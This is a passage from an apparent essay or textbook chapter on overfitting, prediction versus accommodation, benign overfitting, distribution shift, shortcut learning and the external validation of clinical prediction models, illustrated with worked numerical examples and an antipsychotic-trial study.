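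In the drug example, suppose the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3. The log probability is then minus the sum of squared errors divided by 0.18, plus a constant that can be ignored because it is the same for both families. The line has a sum of 0.082 and two parameters, so its AIC score is −0.45 − 2 = −2.45. The parabola fits perfectly and has three parameters, so it scores 0 − 3 = −3, and the line scores higher. But if a researcher instead assumed a standard deviation of 0.1, the line would score −6.1 and the parabola would score higher. The ranking changes at a standard deviation of about 0.2, and three data points are too few to show which standard deviation is right.

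Forster and Sober thought the criterion explained why scientists should care about simplicity. Simpler families of models tend to predict better when data are noisy and scarce, and this doesn't depend on nature itself being simple. But with a large enough sample, the criterion favours adding any parameter that captures something real.

They also raised a difficulty for their own proposal. The family whose only member is y = 1.65x − 0.35x², with both numbers fixed, has no adjustable parameters, so k = 0, and it fits the data perfectly. Its score of 0 is better than the line's, although it makes exactly the predictions the criterion was supposed to penalise. *Simplicity and the Sub Family Problem for Model Selection* argues that this happens because nobody had a reason, apart from the data, to consider that family. Balancing fit against simplicity works only for families a researcher has reason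 to compare independent of the data.

This diagnosis seems right, and it means that one has to know something about how the author arrived at a formula to apply the criterion properly. The printed formula doesn't show how many of its numbers the author adjusted to the data.

### Prediction against accommodation

Philosophers have long debated whether the way a theory was built affects how strongly data support it. A theory accommodates the data that a scientist used to build it, and predicts any other data it fits, even if someone had already collected them. Predictivists hold that predicted data support a theory more strongly than accommodated data.

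According to the extreme version, the null support thesis, data give no support to a theory that someone built to fit them. Colin Howson refuted it with an example. A person draws many tickets from an urn, replacing each one, and then proposes that the proportion of black tickets in the urn is close to the proportion in the draws. The draws support this hypothesis well, even though the person used them to form it. Fitting a model to data is therefore not a fault in itself, and the line's slope of 0.95 deserves some credence despite coming from the same three measurements as the parabola.

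John Worrall, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, distinguishes support for a value calculated using a theory from support for the theory itself. Passing sodium light through two slits produces bright and dark bands, from which physicists can calculate the light's wavelength. The bands support that value if light is a wave, but using them this way gives little support to the wave theory. Similarly, the three measurements yield a coefficient of −0.35 if the relation is a parabola. They provide no evidence that it is a parabola, because any three measurements at different doses lie on a parabola or a straight line. The explanation that the drug turns toxic depends on the relation being a parabola.

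Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, use overfitting to work out when prediction has an advantage over accommodation. They imagine two scientists, Penny and Annie. Penny fits a curve to part of the data and then predicts the rest accurately, while Annie fits her curve to all of the data. Hitchcock and Sober ask whose curve is likely to be more accurate on data that neither scientist has seen.

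If Penny and Annie arrive at the same curve, it is equally accurate whoever proposed it. An outsider who can calculate both AIC scores should go by the scores and ignore how each curve was reached. If both scientists choose their curves by AIC, Annie's is preferable because she used more data. Penny's is preferable if both fitted their data exactly, since she could not have overfitted the points she had yet to see. Hers is also preferable if nobody else knows what the curves are or how the two scientists chose them, because her successful predictions suggest that she avoided overfitting and there is no comparable evidence about Annie. Hitchcock and Sober conclude that accommodation is a poor method only when it fails to guard against overfitting.

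A fourth measurement in the drug example shows why a successful prediction can be informative. Suppose the benefit at x = 3 is 3.1. The line fitted to the first three points predicted about 3.0, and the parabola predicted 1.8. A researcher who insists on exact fits can still add a cubic term to fit all four points. The prediction at x = 4 then changes from the parabola's 1.0 to 6.2. The researcher has fitted every measurement so far without getting any better at predicting the next one.

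An accurate prediction is evidence that a scientist balanced fit against simplicity if such success is more probable when scientists do this than when they overfit. Lee (2011), in *Hitchcock and Sober on Weak Predictivism*, finds two comparisons of this kind, called likelihood inequalities, at the core of the predictivist argument and contends that there is no good reason to believe the second. If Lee is right, the reasoning from Penny's success to her method lacks a necessary step. Lee also maintains that the predictivist argument has a surprising implication in favour of accommodation.

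Apart from Lee's objection, the strength of such evidence depends heavily on where the new data lie. At x = 0.5 the original parabola predicts 0.74, while the true value is 0.5. This error of 0.24 is smaller than the typical measurement error, so a single new measurement there would hardly distinguish the parabola from the line. Douglas and Magnus (2013) argue in *State of the field* that because overfitted curves predict badly, a scientist who predicts well has not overfitted. This is too strong, because an overfitted curve may predict acceptably between its data points and fail badly beyond them.

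Douglas and Magnus make a better point about the limits of AIC. Scientists are often unsure whether its assumptions hold, and they never fully know how a theory relates to its evidence, so successful prediction can give them reassurance that a formula can't. Douglas and Magnus also stress that the argument concerns the step from data to a pattern, such as the true curve behind a scatter of points. A theory of why the pattern exists needs further support.

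Syrjänen doubts that prediction adds much even to the first step, because an accommodator can have most of the benefits of new data. Suppose one researcher builds a model on a dataset of 200 cases and uses it to predict a second, independent dataset of the same size, while another researcher builds a model on both. If both researchers use cross-validation, which holds out each part of the data in turn, Syrjänen sees no good reason to prefer the first researcher's model, and some reason to prefer the second's because it draws on more data. Large samples also reduce overfitting directly. With 200 cases and five unrelated predictors that each correlate 0.4 with the outcome, the share of variation that a regression appears to explain is within 0.01 of the true figure.

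Syrjänen's example of brain scans shows the value of independent data. Researchers built a model that estimates a person's age from a scan, and cross-validation put its typical error at about four years. The error doubled on scans from another country and another machine, then fell when the researchers added some of those scans to the training data. Trying to predict the new dataset had mainly exposed a fault, and accommodating part of it improved the model.

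Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, argues that accommodation has an advantage unrelated to curve-fitting. A scientist who has publicly committed to a hypothesis has a motive to doctor the data to fit it, whereas one who builds the hypothesis after seeing the data does not, so accommodated data are more likely to be genuine. Dellsén accepts that prediction can also have advantages, and suggests that a healthy science would contain both kinds of researcher.

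Syrjänen's case is persuasive where scientists publish their data, model and method. It is less persuasive for a hospital that buys a model from a company and cannot find out how many versions the company tried. Like someone who knows neither Annie's curve nor how she chose it, the hospital cannot tell from a good fit to the company's data whether the model will predict well for other patients. An accurate forecast for the hospital's own patients would be evidence that it does, but much weaker evidence about any mechanism the company describes.

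### Networks that fit noise and still predict well

Large neural networks often fit their training data exactly and still predict well, although the parabola suggests that a model with enough parameters to fit every data point exactly will predict badly. Researchers call it benign overfitting when a model fits noise in its training data and still predicts well.

As researchers make a model larger, its error on new cases first falls because the model captures more of the real pattern, then rises because it begins to fit noise. The error peaks near the size at which the model can just fit every training case, and falls again at larger sizes. This pattern is called double descent. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) attributes it to well-chosen inductive biases, and reports later work with curves that have any number of peaks. Double descent can also occur during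 the training of a model of fixed size, which *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026) examines.

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that neither phenomenon is peculiar to neural networks or requires a new theory of learning. Double descent has been studied since at least 1989 and also occurs in simple linear models. Wilson's explanation relies on soft inductive biases, which means allowing a very large class of functions but making the algorithm prefer simple ones among those that fit the data.

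The parabola illustrates a soft bias if the algorithm minimises the sum of squared errors plus 2c², where c is the coefficient on x². The family still has three adjustable parameters, but c moves closer to zero, from −0.35 to −0.09, and the prediction at x = 4 rises from 1.0 to 3.2. With more data, the squared errors would outweigh the penalty, and the curve could bend as much as the true function does. Wilson does the same on a larger scale with polynomials of degree 15, adding penalties that grow with the power of x. Over 100 repeated fits, the penalised polynomial predicted as well as or better than a simple parabola and an unpenalised polynomial of degree 15, whatever the sample size and the complexity of the true function. Counting the penalised polynomial's parameters, as AIC does, would have been misleading.

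A soft bias also changes the mathematical guarantee. The bound for a million candidates gave all of them equal treatment. Wilson uses an old variant in which the analyst divides a total weight of 1 among the candidates before seeing the data. For a loss between 0 and 1, a function with weight w then satisfies

risk ≤ sample error + √((ln(1/w) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

except with probability δ. If a million candidates share the weight equally, ln(1/w) is just the logarithm of a million. But the analyst can give simple functions more weight, for instance by giving a function that fits into C bits of computer storage a weight of roughly 2 to the power −C. With 50,000 training cases, a function that fits into 1,000 bits has a margin of about eight percentage points at 95% assurance, however many parameters the original network had. Wilson cites a bound of this type that puts the error of a network with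 millions of parameters at no more than 16.6% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

This is a good explanation of why networks capable of fitting random labels do well on real ones, but it is less complete for networks that have fitted some random labels. Suppose someone flips 10% of 50,000 yes-or-no labels at random and a network reproduces all the resulting labels. The list of flips alone takes up about 23,000 bits, and any description of the network must contain that information. The margin is then about 40 points, which makes the bound nearly useless. The network may still predict well, but this bound doesn't explain why.

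Wilson's own experiment with altered CIFAR-10 labels supports the same conclusion. A Gaussian process, a flexible statistical method much older than deep learning, fitted the altered labels perfectly and still predicted reasonably well, but its accuracy declined steadily as the number of altered labels rose, so benign overfitting is a matter of degree. Of the two definitions of overfitting, only the one that leads us to expect a simpler model to do better makes benign overfitting puzzling. *What is overfitting?* points out that the other, a gap between sample error and risk, is compatible with good predictions.

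Wilson's account of double descent relies on effective dimensionality, roughly the number of directions in which the data determine the model's parameters. As parameters are added, this number rises until the model can just fit the data. Beyond that point, many parameter settings fit equally well, and a growing share of them can be altered slightly without spoiling the fit, so training is more likely to find one of these. Wilson shows effective dimensionality falling along with test error during the second descent in both a neural network and a linear model.

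### Whether local explanations survive

A model that overfits benignly has still fitted noise, so the argument about explanations applies to any features the noise produced. Good average accuracy shows only that these features do little harm to typical predictions, and they may do much more harm to an explanation of a particular output.

In the drug example, suppose we add a narrow spike to the straight line at each of the three doses, 0.02 wide at its base and just tall enough to reach the measurement. The new curve fits the data exactly. It coincides with the line across 98% of the range from 0 to 2, so its predictions for randomly chosen doses in that range are almost as good as the line's. A common kind of local explanation reports how much the output would change if an input changed slightly. At a dose of 1.3, the reported change is 0.95 per unit, close to the truth. At 0.995 it is about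 24 per unit, and just above 1 it is about −22. The predicted benefit at 0.995 is off by less than 0.2, but an explanation based on the slope there is badly wrong.

A function with low average error can still have sharp spikes, because low average error limits how far its values are from the truth on average but doesn't limit the slopes between nearby values. A real network need not have such spikes. Noise might instead change its function slightly everywhere, leaving most slopes roughly right. Which of these happens has to be tested for each kind of model, and the score on held-out data is the same in either case.

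Explanations that cite individual weights have a different problem. Suppose a clinic records the dose twice, in two identical columns, and a linear model predicts the benefit from both. Weights of 1 and 0 give perfect predictions, and so do 0 and 1, or −4 and 5. An algorithm that favours small weights gives each column 0.5, or 0.01 if there are 100 identical columns, and the predictions are still perfect. But a reader who judges the columns by their weights could conclude that the first is all-important, irrelevant or harmful, depending on the algorithm. Wilson notes that something similar happens in linear models beyond the point of exact fit, where additional parameters spread the signal more thinly and the data determine each one less firmly. The additional parameters that improve the predictions also make the individual weights less informative.

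In this case a coarser explanation still holds. Increasing the dose by one unit raises all the columns together, and the predicted benefit rises by one unit under any of these choices of weights. The original parabolas also had the same average rise between 0 and 2, although they bent differently. It therefore seems too pessimistic to reject every explanation drawn from a model that has fitted noise, though good predictions alone don't seem enough to justify accepting one.

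A researcher can check an explanation by changing some of the training data within the range of the noise, refitting the model and comparing the results. The parabola's bend fails this test when the middle measurement moves from 1.3 to 0.7. Explanations based on the spiked curve's slope near x = 1 also fail, because the spike then points downwards, while the slope at x = 1.3 stays the same. Passing the test shows that an explanation does not depend on the particular noise in the sample. But a bend produced by an instrument that always reads too high at medium doses would also pass every time.

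## When the data in use differ from the data in training

A model that has learned a bend from a faulty instrument will mispredict readings at a clinic whose instrument is accurate. Held-out data from the faulty instrument contain the same bend, so testing the model on them will not reveal the error. Researchers call any difference between the training distribution P and the deployment distribution Q a distribution shift.

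### What can change

The probability of an input x together with an outcome y factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y)

Here P(x) is how common each input is, and P(y | x) is how likely each outcome is for a given input. P(y) is how common each outcome is, and P(x | y) is how common each input is among cases with a given outcome. The main kinds of shift differ in which of these factors changes.

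- In an input shift (also called covariate shift), P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same. The two schizophrenia trials recruited patients of different ages. If patients with identical facts had the same chance of remission in both trials, moving a model from one to the other would be a pure input shift.
- In a label shift, P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays the same. Suppose a symptom appears in 80% of infected people and 20% of others. When half of a clinic's patients are infected, a patient with the symptom has an 80% chance of infection. When a tenth are infected, the chance is 31%. The disease looks the same as before, but the right forecast has changed.
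- In a concept shift, P(y | x) changes because the link between input and outcome is different. By the end of 2022, the new variants of COVID-19 caused a dry cough and loss of smell less often than the virus of 2020 had.

The COVID example comes from *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023), which classifies it as label shift. That seems to be a mistake, because the signs of the disease changed as well as the number of people who had it.

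Training data can differ from the data in use because of how people collect them. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) mentions a handwriting dataset whose makers throw out illegible characters, which removes some characters more often than others. It also mentions models of electricity demand that fail as the climate changes and renewable energy spreads. Sometimes the data in use include a new class, as when a classifier trained only on pictures of dogs and cats receives a picture of a fox.

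Zhao warns that naming a shift helps only if the part assumed to stay the same does stay the same. That assumption is harder to check than the part that changes. On the first day, a clinic can compare its patients' ages with those of the trial's patients, but it has to wait three months to find out whether the same facts still predict remission.

Using a model can also change Q. The pneumonia model that rated asthmatic patients as low-risk would have changed it by altering their treatment. Freiesleben and Grote describe a hospital that uses a model to decide which COVID patients get priority. High-risk patients, or people who distrust algorithms, may then go elsewhere, leaving the hospital with a different mix of patients. Loan applicants may learn that making small transactions raises their credit score, and the transactions then stop indicating who will repay. The lender can refit the model,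 but applicants can adapt to the new one too. Stable points, where a model predicts well for the population its own use has produced, exist only under demanding conditions.

### Correcting an input shift by reweighting

If only the inputs have shifted, old data can still reveal the risk on the new distribution. Let r(x) be the model's average loss on cases with input x. It is the same under P and Q, because P(y | x) has not changed. The risk on Q is then

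R_Q(f) = Σ q(x) r(x) = Σ p(x) · [q(x)/p(x)] · r(x)

where p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of x in training and in use. The right-hand side is an average over the training distribution in which each case has weight q(x)/p(x).

Suppose 80% of the training patients are under 40, but only 20% of the clinic's patients are. The model errs on 10% of younger patients and 30% of older ones, so its error rate is 14% in training and 26% at the clinic. A developer can estimate the clinic's rate from the training patients by weighting each age group by its share at the clinic divided by its share in training. Younger patients get a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and older patients a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The weighted error rate is 0.8 × 0.25 × 10% + 0.2 × 4 × 30% = 26%, which matches the rate at the clinic. The developer can also use these weights when fitting the model, so that each age group counts in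 proportion to its share of the clinic's patients.

Reweighting makes estimates less precise. By the usual formula for weighted samples, 1,000 training patients with these weights give about as much precision as 308 patients drawn from the clinic itself. If only 1% of the training patients were over 40, their weight would be 80 and the 1,000 patients would give about as much precision as 16. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) describes a guarantee for reweighted classifiers that also weakens as the Rényi divergence between the two distributions grows. One version of that divergence is the logarithm of the average squared weight. The average squared weight is 3.25 in the first case and 64 in the second.

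If the training data contain nobody over 40, p(x) is zero for these patients and their weights are undefined. Reweighting therefore requires that every input that occurs in use could also occur in training, in addition to the unchanged labelling rule that Mohri lists as a condition in *Advanced Machine Learning*. Zhao proves that every other method also needs some assumption of this kind. Two possible worlds could have the same outcomes for everyone aged 40 or under and opposite outcomes for everyone older. Training data from the two worlds would be identical, so a learner would produce the same model in both, and each of its predictions for an older patient would be wrong in one of them. If 80% of the clinic's patients are over 40, the model errs on at least 40% of all patients in at least one of the two worlds.

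The weights are also hard to estimate. With 91 facts per patient, hardly any two patients share the same x, so counting how often each x occurs doesn't work. Estimating the weights requires a model of the ratio q(x)/p(x), with its own assumptions.

### A bound on the risk in a new setting

Consider a spam filter fitted to the email of existing users and then given to a new user, who has not marked any messages as spam. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly such a filter can do, and the limit does not require the relation between input and label to stay the same. For every f in the class of candidate functions,

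R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + ½d(P, Q) + λ

- R_P(f) is the training risk, which an ordinary held-out test estimates.
- ½d(P, Q) measures the distance between the two distributions of inputs. Take any two candidates and compare how often they disagree with each other on the old email and on the new. The largest change in that rate, over all pairs, is ½d. Estimating it takes no labels.
- λ is the combined error of the best single model for both settings, meaning the smallest value of R_P(h) + R_Q(h) that any one candidate h achieves. If the new user's idea of spam is the reverse of everyone else's, λ is large.

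To prove the bound, let h be the best joint candidate. On the new email, f's error rate is at most h's error rate plus the rate at which f and h disagree. That disagreement rate is at most ½d higher than the rate on the old email. On the old email, f and h can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which happens at most R_P(f) + R_P(h) of the time. Adding these up gives the bound.

Suppose a filter errs on 2% of old email, and the rate at which any two candidate filters disagree changes by at most 10 percentage points between the old email and the new user's email. If the candidate with the lowest combined error on both errs on 1% of the old email and 3% of the new, then the original filter errs on at most 16% of the new user's email.

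The bound is hard to apply. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that measuring λ usually takes at least some labelled data from the new setting, which the user lacks. Estimating the distance from a sample also adds a term to the bound. For weighted sums of 91 facts, reducing this term to five points takes roughly 20 million unlabelled patients from each setting, according to the formula from Ben-David and colleagues.

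Some developers try to shrink the distance by having the model transform its inputs until a second classifier cannot tell which setting a case came from. Zhao points out that this can raise λ, because the setting may carry information about the answer. I think the bound is much more useful as a list of what could go wrong than as a source of numbers.

### When the wrong rule wins the test

A picture classifier may recognise cows in fields but miss one on a beach, because it has learned to rely on grass. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that does well on standard tests but fails under different conditions.

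Suppose a model has to tell cows from camels. The background (grass for cows, sand for camels) matches the animal in 95% of the training pictures, but in only 50% of the pictures the model sees in use. A rule based on the animal's shape is right 90% of the time, whether or not the background matches.

| | In training | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Background rule is right | 95% | 50% |
| Shape rule is right | 90% | 90% |
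| The two rules disagree | 14% | 50% |

A developer who compares the rules on 1,000 held-out training pictures will almost certainly choose the background rule, because the shape rule would do at least as well in only about one such test in 100,000. A larger test set makes this wrong choice even more likely.

Letting the model use both features doesn't help. On the training pictures where the rules disagree, the background rule is right 68% of the time, so the most accurate predictor uses only the background. The background rule reflects a real regularity of P, and no rule using these two features predicts new pictures from P better, so this isn't overfitting.

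The bound of Ben-David and colleagues doesn't help with the choice either. With these two rules as the only candidates, the distance term is 50% − 14% = 36 points. The best joint model is the shape rule, so λ is 10% + 10% = 20 points. The background rule's bound is 5 + 36 + 20 = 61%, and its actual error in use is 50%. The shape rule's bound is 10 + 36 + 20 = 66%, and its actual error in use is 10%. The two bounds differ only in the training risk, so choosing the rule with the lower bound again selects the background rule.

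A little information about Q would be enough to choose between the two rules. On 50 labelled pictures from the place of use, the shape rule would get about 45 right and the background rule about 25. Training on several sources in which the background matches the label to different degrees can also show which feature is stable, and some causal methods use this idea.

Whether a feature is a harmful shortcut depends on where people intend to use the model. If the background matched in 92% of the pictures in use, for example, the background rule would still be better than a rule based on shape.

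### When the test cannot choose

Geirhos and colleagues also built a set of pictures, each showing a star or a moon. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, the moons were always at the top left or bottom right, and the stars were larger. The pictures could therefore be sorted by shape, by location or by counting white pixels, and testing on similar pictures cannot show which rule a model has learned. A simple neural network learned to use location, and its accuracy fell to chance on pictures in which location no longer indicated the shape.

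D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. One of their examples is a model of an epidemic fitted to its early weeks. Suppose that in version A of such a model, each infected person infects 0.3 others a day and stays infectious for ten days on average, while in version B each infects 1.2 others a day and stays infectious for one day on average. The early growth rate is the infection rate minus the recovery rate, which is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 a day in A and 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 a day in B. The early curves are the same, so both versions fit held-out days from those weeks equally well. But under the standard equations, 30% of the population is infected at the peak in A and 1.5%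 in B. Among the versions that D'Amour and colleagues compared, the peaks differed by orders of magnitude.

In a comparison of 1,000 genetic risk scores, how well a score did among British people hardly predicted how well it did among others, with a correlation of 0.135. A low correlation can be expected when scores do almost equally well on the British data, because their ranking there is then largely due to chance. Someone choosing a score for non-British patients would therefore learn very little from the British ranking.

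A difference between the training data and the data in use creates a special problem when people treat a model's output as a measurement. Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, imagines two thermometers with calibrations learned from data. Both pass the usual accuracy tests, yet their readings differ by an amount that depends on the temperature. A robustness test varies the conditions for one thermometer. Žliobaitė proposes also checking whether different thermometers that the same training procedure could have produced give the same reading.

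Such comparisons need no labels, so a clinic could train a model several times and run all the versions on its own patients. If two versions disagree about remission for 30% of the patients, one of them is wrong in each of those cases, so the worse one must be wrong for at least 15% of all the patients. Agreement is weaker evidence because all the versions can make the same mistake, as they would in the cow example, where every competent learner would rely on the background.

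### What "out of distribution" means

Strictly, "out of distribution" describes a source of cases, though people often use it for a single case that is unlike the training data. A 70-year-old patient may be a rare case from the training distribution, so one such patient cannot show that the distribution has changed. In practice, the phrase can refer to inputs from a new region, new combinations of familiar features, or a new source such as another hospital.

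*Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes diversity shift, where the test inputs lie in a region absent from training, from correlation shift, where an association in the training data disappears or reverses. The cow on the beach is an example of correlation shift if the training pictures included some beaches, and arguably of diversity shift if they included none.

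Whether a gap in the training data counts as a new region depends on the function being learned as well as on where the data lie. Dimitriadis and colleagues treat a gap as out of distribution only if it is about as wide as the distance over which the function changes. If the function is cos(x) and there are no data within 0.1 of x = 0, a straight line drawn across the gap is wrong by at most 0.005. If the function is cos(10x), the line is wrong by up to 0.46, although the gap and the inputs are the same. Someone who doesn't know the function therefore cannot tell from the inputs alone which gaps matter.

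Whether an input differs from the training data also depends on how we describe it. For a model of electricity demand, tomorrow's date is later than every date in the training data, but if we describe days by month and temperature instead, tomorrow is probably similar to days already in the data. Similarly, if the training data contain red squares and blue circles, a red circle is new only when we consider colour and shape together.

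Freiesleben and Grote note that people disagree about where to draw a geometric boundary around the training data. A common choice is the convex hull, the smallest region that contains every point and every straight line between points. If the remission model's 91 facts were independent and normally distributed, a typical new patient would lie about 9.5 standard deviations from the average. The furthest of 600 training patients would reach only about 3 standard deviations in that patient's direction. Nearly every new patient would therefore fall outside the hull, including those from the same distribution as the training patients.

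The training distribution P is hard even to describe for models trained on much of the web. Zhao calls it a mixture of many sources that outsiders usually cannot inspect. A benchmark that looks new may still resemble data in the mixture or be part of it. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, cite OpenAI's finding that leading models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions to a well-known programming benchmark.

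Such a mixture probably gives nearly every kind of text some small probability, so few uses lie strictly outside it. But text that is rare in training can be common in use. If a dialect makes up a millionth of the training text and all of the text in use, reweighting the training data to match gives that dialect a weight of a million. The task can change too. Zhao counts new tools, new ways of phrasing requests and new scoring rules as shifts for a language model, even when the words are familiar. I doubt that "is this out of distribution?" has a useful general answer for these models. It is better to ask what has changed and whether the model depended on it.

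### Robustness and extrapolation

Freiesleben and Grote make a similar complaint about "out-of-distribution generalisation". The phrase leaves open which distribution the model should cope with and how large a drop in accuracy is acceptable. Their definition of robustness requires people to specify both. It has four parts:

- the target, which is the thing that should stay stable;
- the modifier, which is the thing that changes;
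- the domain, which is the range of changes under consideration;
- the tolerance, which is how much the target may move.

A target is robust to a modifier if changing the modifier within the domain never changes the target by more than the tolerance. For the remission model fitted to established schizophrenia, the target is balanced accuracy, the modifier is the patient population, and the domain is the two trials. Balanced accuracy fell by 5.5 points, from 69.0% to 63.5%, so the model is robust with a tolerance of six points but not five.

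Oddly, this definition makes a coin toss perfectly robust, since its accuracy is 50% everywhere. Freiesleben and Grote respond that questions about robustness make sense only for a model that already generalises well on its training distribution. As written, the definition also counts a large improvement as a failure of robustness, so most users would want the tolerance to apply only to drops.

Robustness is broader than extrapolation. On their account, extrapolating means predicting for inputs outside the training data while P(y | x) stays the same, as when the straight line predicted the drug's benefit at a dose of 4. Robustness also covers changes in P(y | x) itself, as with the new COVID variants. Its target can be something other than accuracy, such as an explanation that someone might want to stay the same when they refit the model.

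### Environments that never repeat

Some critics think that no amount of care about shifts will be enough. Landgrebe and Smith argue that artificial general intelligence is impossible, and part of their case concerns the environment in which people live. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A low test error guarantees future accuracy only if training, test and deployment data come from one fixed distribution.
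2. Human beings and their surroundings are complex systems, and their behaviour is non-ergodic.
3. The deployment distribution therefore always differs from the training distribution.
4. So a low test error guarantees nothing about future performance.
5. So learned models cannot cope with such environments.

A process is ergodic if the average along one long run equals the average over all the runs that could have happened. Landgrebe and Smith give an example of a gamble that is not ergodic. In each round, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average wealth of all players grows by 5% a round, but a typical player loses about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, the average is about 130 times the starting sum, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has half a percent of the starting sum left.

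Even if we grant the first four steps, the fifth does not follow, because losing a guarantee means only that failure is possible. The shape rule loses its guarantee when the cows move to the beach, but it is still right 90% of the time. In the gamble, the distribution of wealth keeps changing, but the rule "multiply by 1.5 or 0.6" holds in every round, and a model could learn it from the first few hundred. Landgrebe and Smith say that this simple example doesn't generalise to real complex systems. That may be true, but then something other than non-ergodicity has to explain why learning fails in those systems.

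The size of the shift also matters, since a small one can persist without noticeable harm. If no event's probability differs by more than one percentage point between P and Q, a model's error rate cannot differ by more than one point either, because "the model errs" is itself an event.

Tamang and colleagues overgeneralise in the same way, though less severely, when they write that a model trained in the ordinary way "will perform poorly" whenever the distributions differ. The first-episode remission model is a counterexample, because it did slightly better in the other trial than in the trial it was trained on.

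Landgrebe and Smith's own description of people makes it hard to believe the stronger claim that in human affairs no useful relation between input and outcome lasts long enough for a model to exploit. They say that the brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation. If so, at least one kind of system can succeed in an environment that never repeats. They would answer that the brain does something no mathematical model can reproduce, but that is a separate claim, which the argument about distributions does not support.

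Landgrebe and Smith also predict that tests built from constantly renewed, unseen material will show that machines cannot cope with it. They acknowledge that failures on existing benchmarks don't prove incapacity, and that models continue to make measurable progress on tests designed to resist leaks. One such test uses programming tasks from private code. When it came out in 2025, leading models solved about 23% of its tasks, compared with over 70% on the older public benchmark, although the new tasks were also longer and harder. A model that could handle only what it had already seen should have solved almost none. Private code presumably resembles public code in many ways, and a model can use that similarity even though the two distributions differ.

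## How models have fared outside the setting they were built in

A user who knows that new cases will differ from the training data still doesn't know how much accuracy the model will lose. Someone has to measure the loss, and "tested accuracy" can refer to several quite different measurements.

### What each kind of test can show

| Source of the test cases | Claim that a good score supports |
|---|---|
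| The training sample itself | The model fits the cases it came from |
| A random part of the sample, held out once | The model predicts new cases from the same source |
| Each part of the sample in turn (cross-validation) | The fitting procedure yields models that predict new cases from the same source |
| The same place at a later time | The model has survived whatever changed there in the meantime |
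| Another site | The model works at that site, and perhaps at similar ones |
| Several settings, each left out in turn | The procedure tends to yield models that work in a new setting of that kind |

*Computational approaches to treatment response prediction in major depression using brain activity*, a review, excluded many studies that reported only a score on the training sample. The remaining studies had a median of 47 patients. With so few, even when each patient is predicted by a model trained on all the others, the estimated accuracy can be off by up to about 15%. Most of these studies reported accuracies above 80%, the level at which a prediction would be considered clinically useful.

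Cross-validation fits a new model for each part of the data it holds out, so its score measures how well the fitting procedure performs. The model a clinic receives usually comes from a final fit to all the data, and nobody has tested that model. Testing it on later cases from the same hospital can reveal changes over time, but a model that passes this test can still fail at a hospital in another town.

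Testing models on whole settings left out of training supports the widest claim about generalisation, but each setting counts as only one example. Five trials with 1,500 patients between them therefore give a sample of five. If a procedure produced models that worked in 55% of new trials, it would still pass all five tests about 5% of the time.

Psychiatric prediction models are rarely tested at other sites. Coutts and colleagues cite a review which found that most of the field's prediction models had not been tested on external data and that 94.5% had a high risk of bias. *Predicting Undesired Treatment Outcomes With Machine Learning in Mental Health Care* cites another review, of machine learning for suicide prediction, in which no study trained a model at one site and evaluated it at another.

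### Data leakage

Any of these tests can give too high a score if information about the test cases reaches the model during fitting. This problem, called data leakage, can happen even when researchers hold cases out.

Suppose a researcher has 40 patients and 1,000 genetic markers, each present or absent at random and unrelated to recovery. A given marker will match the outcome in about 20 patients, but there is roughly a 90% chance that the presence or absence of at least one marker will match it in 30 or more. If the researcher picks that marker using all 40 patients and then cross-validates a rule based on it, the rule will score 75% or more on the "held-out" patients, even though its true accuracy is 50%. Choosing the marker again within each training part would give an estimate of 50% on average.

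Less obvious steps can also leak information about the test patients into training. This happens if the researcher fills in a missing symptom score from similar patients, or rescales scores to the sample average, before splitting the data. Coutts and colleagues therefore repeated these steps within each training set.

Developers of weather models test them on whole later years to prevent leakage through time. Weather changes slowly enough that a random split of days would fill the test set with near-copies of training days.

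Testing a model at another site doesn't always expose data leakage. Suppose a model uses hospital records to "predict" whether a patient's first antipsychotic worked, and those records include later prescriptions for clozapine, which doctors mostly give after other antipsychotics have failed. The model will do well at any hospital that keeps similar records, but it will fail on a new patient, whose record doesn't yet contain the prescription.

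### Five antipsychotic trials

*Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, by Adam Chekroud and colleagues (2024), is unusually informative because it applied four of these tests to the same data. The team registered its design in 2016, before it had access to the data, which came from five international trials in an archive at Yale. All five trials randomised people with schizophrenia to an antipsychotic or a placebo and measured symptoms on the same scale at the start and after four weeks. Of 1,962 patients, 1,513 had both measurements: 321 adults in a first episode, two groups of 430 and 481 adults with chronic illness, 99 older adults and 182 teenagers.

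The main outcome was remission, which between 24% and 47% of patients reached, depending on the trial. The models had 217 predictors, including psychiatric history, blood tests, the assigned treatment, and combinations of treatment with other facts. With so many predictors and as few as 99 patients, an ordinary weighted sum would badly overfit. Chekroud's team used an elastic net, which chooses the weights w to minimise

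average loss + λ[α Σ|wⱼ| + ½(1 − α) Σ wⱼ²]

The first sum pushes many weights to exactly zero, and the second keeps the others small. λ sets the strength of the whole penalty, and α sets the balance between its two parts. The team tried 400 combinations of λ and α and kept the one that did best in ten repeats of tenfold cross-validation.

| Test | Mean balanced accuracy | Range | Results above chance |
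|---|---|---|---|
| On the training sample | 0.72 | 0.66–0.77 | 5 of 5 |
| Cross-validation within a trial | 0.60 | 0.56–0.67 | 3 of 5 |
| Trained on one trial, tested on another | 0.54 | 0.48–0.61 | 3 of 20 |
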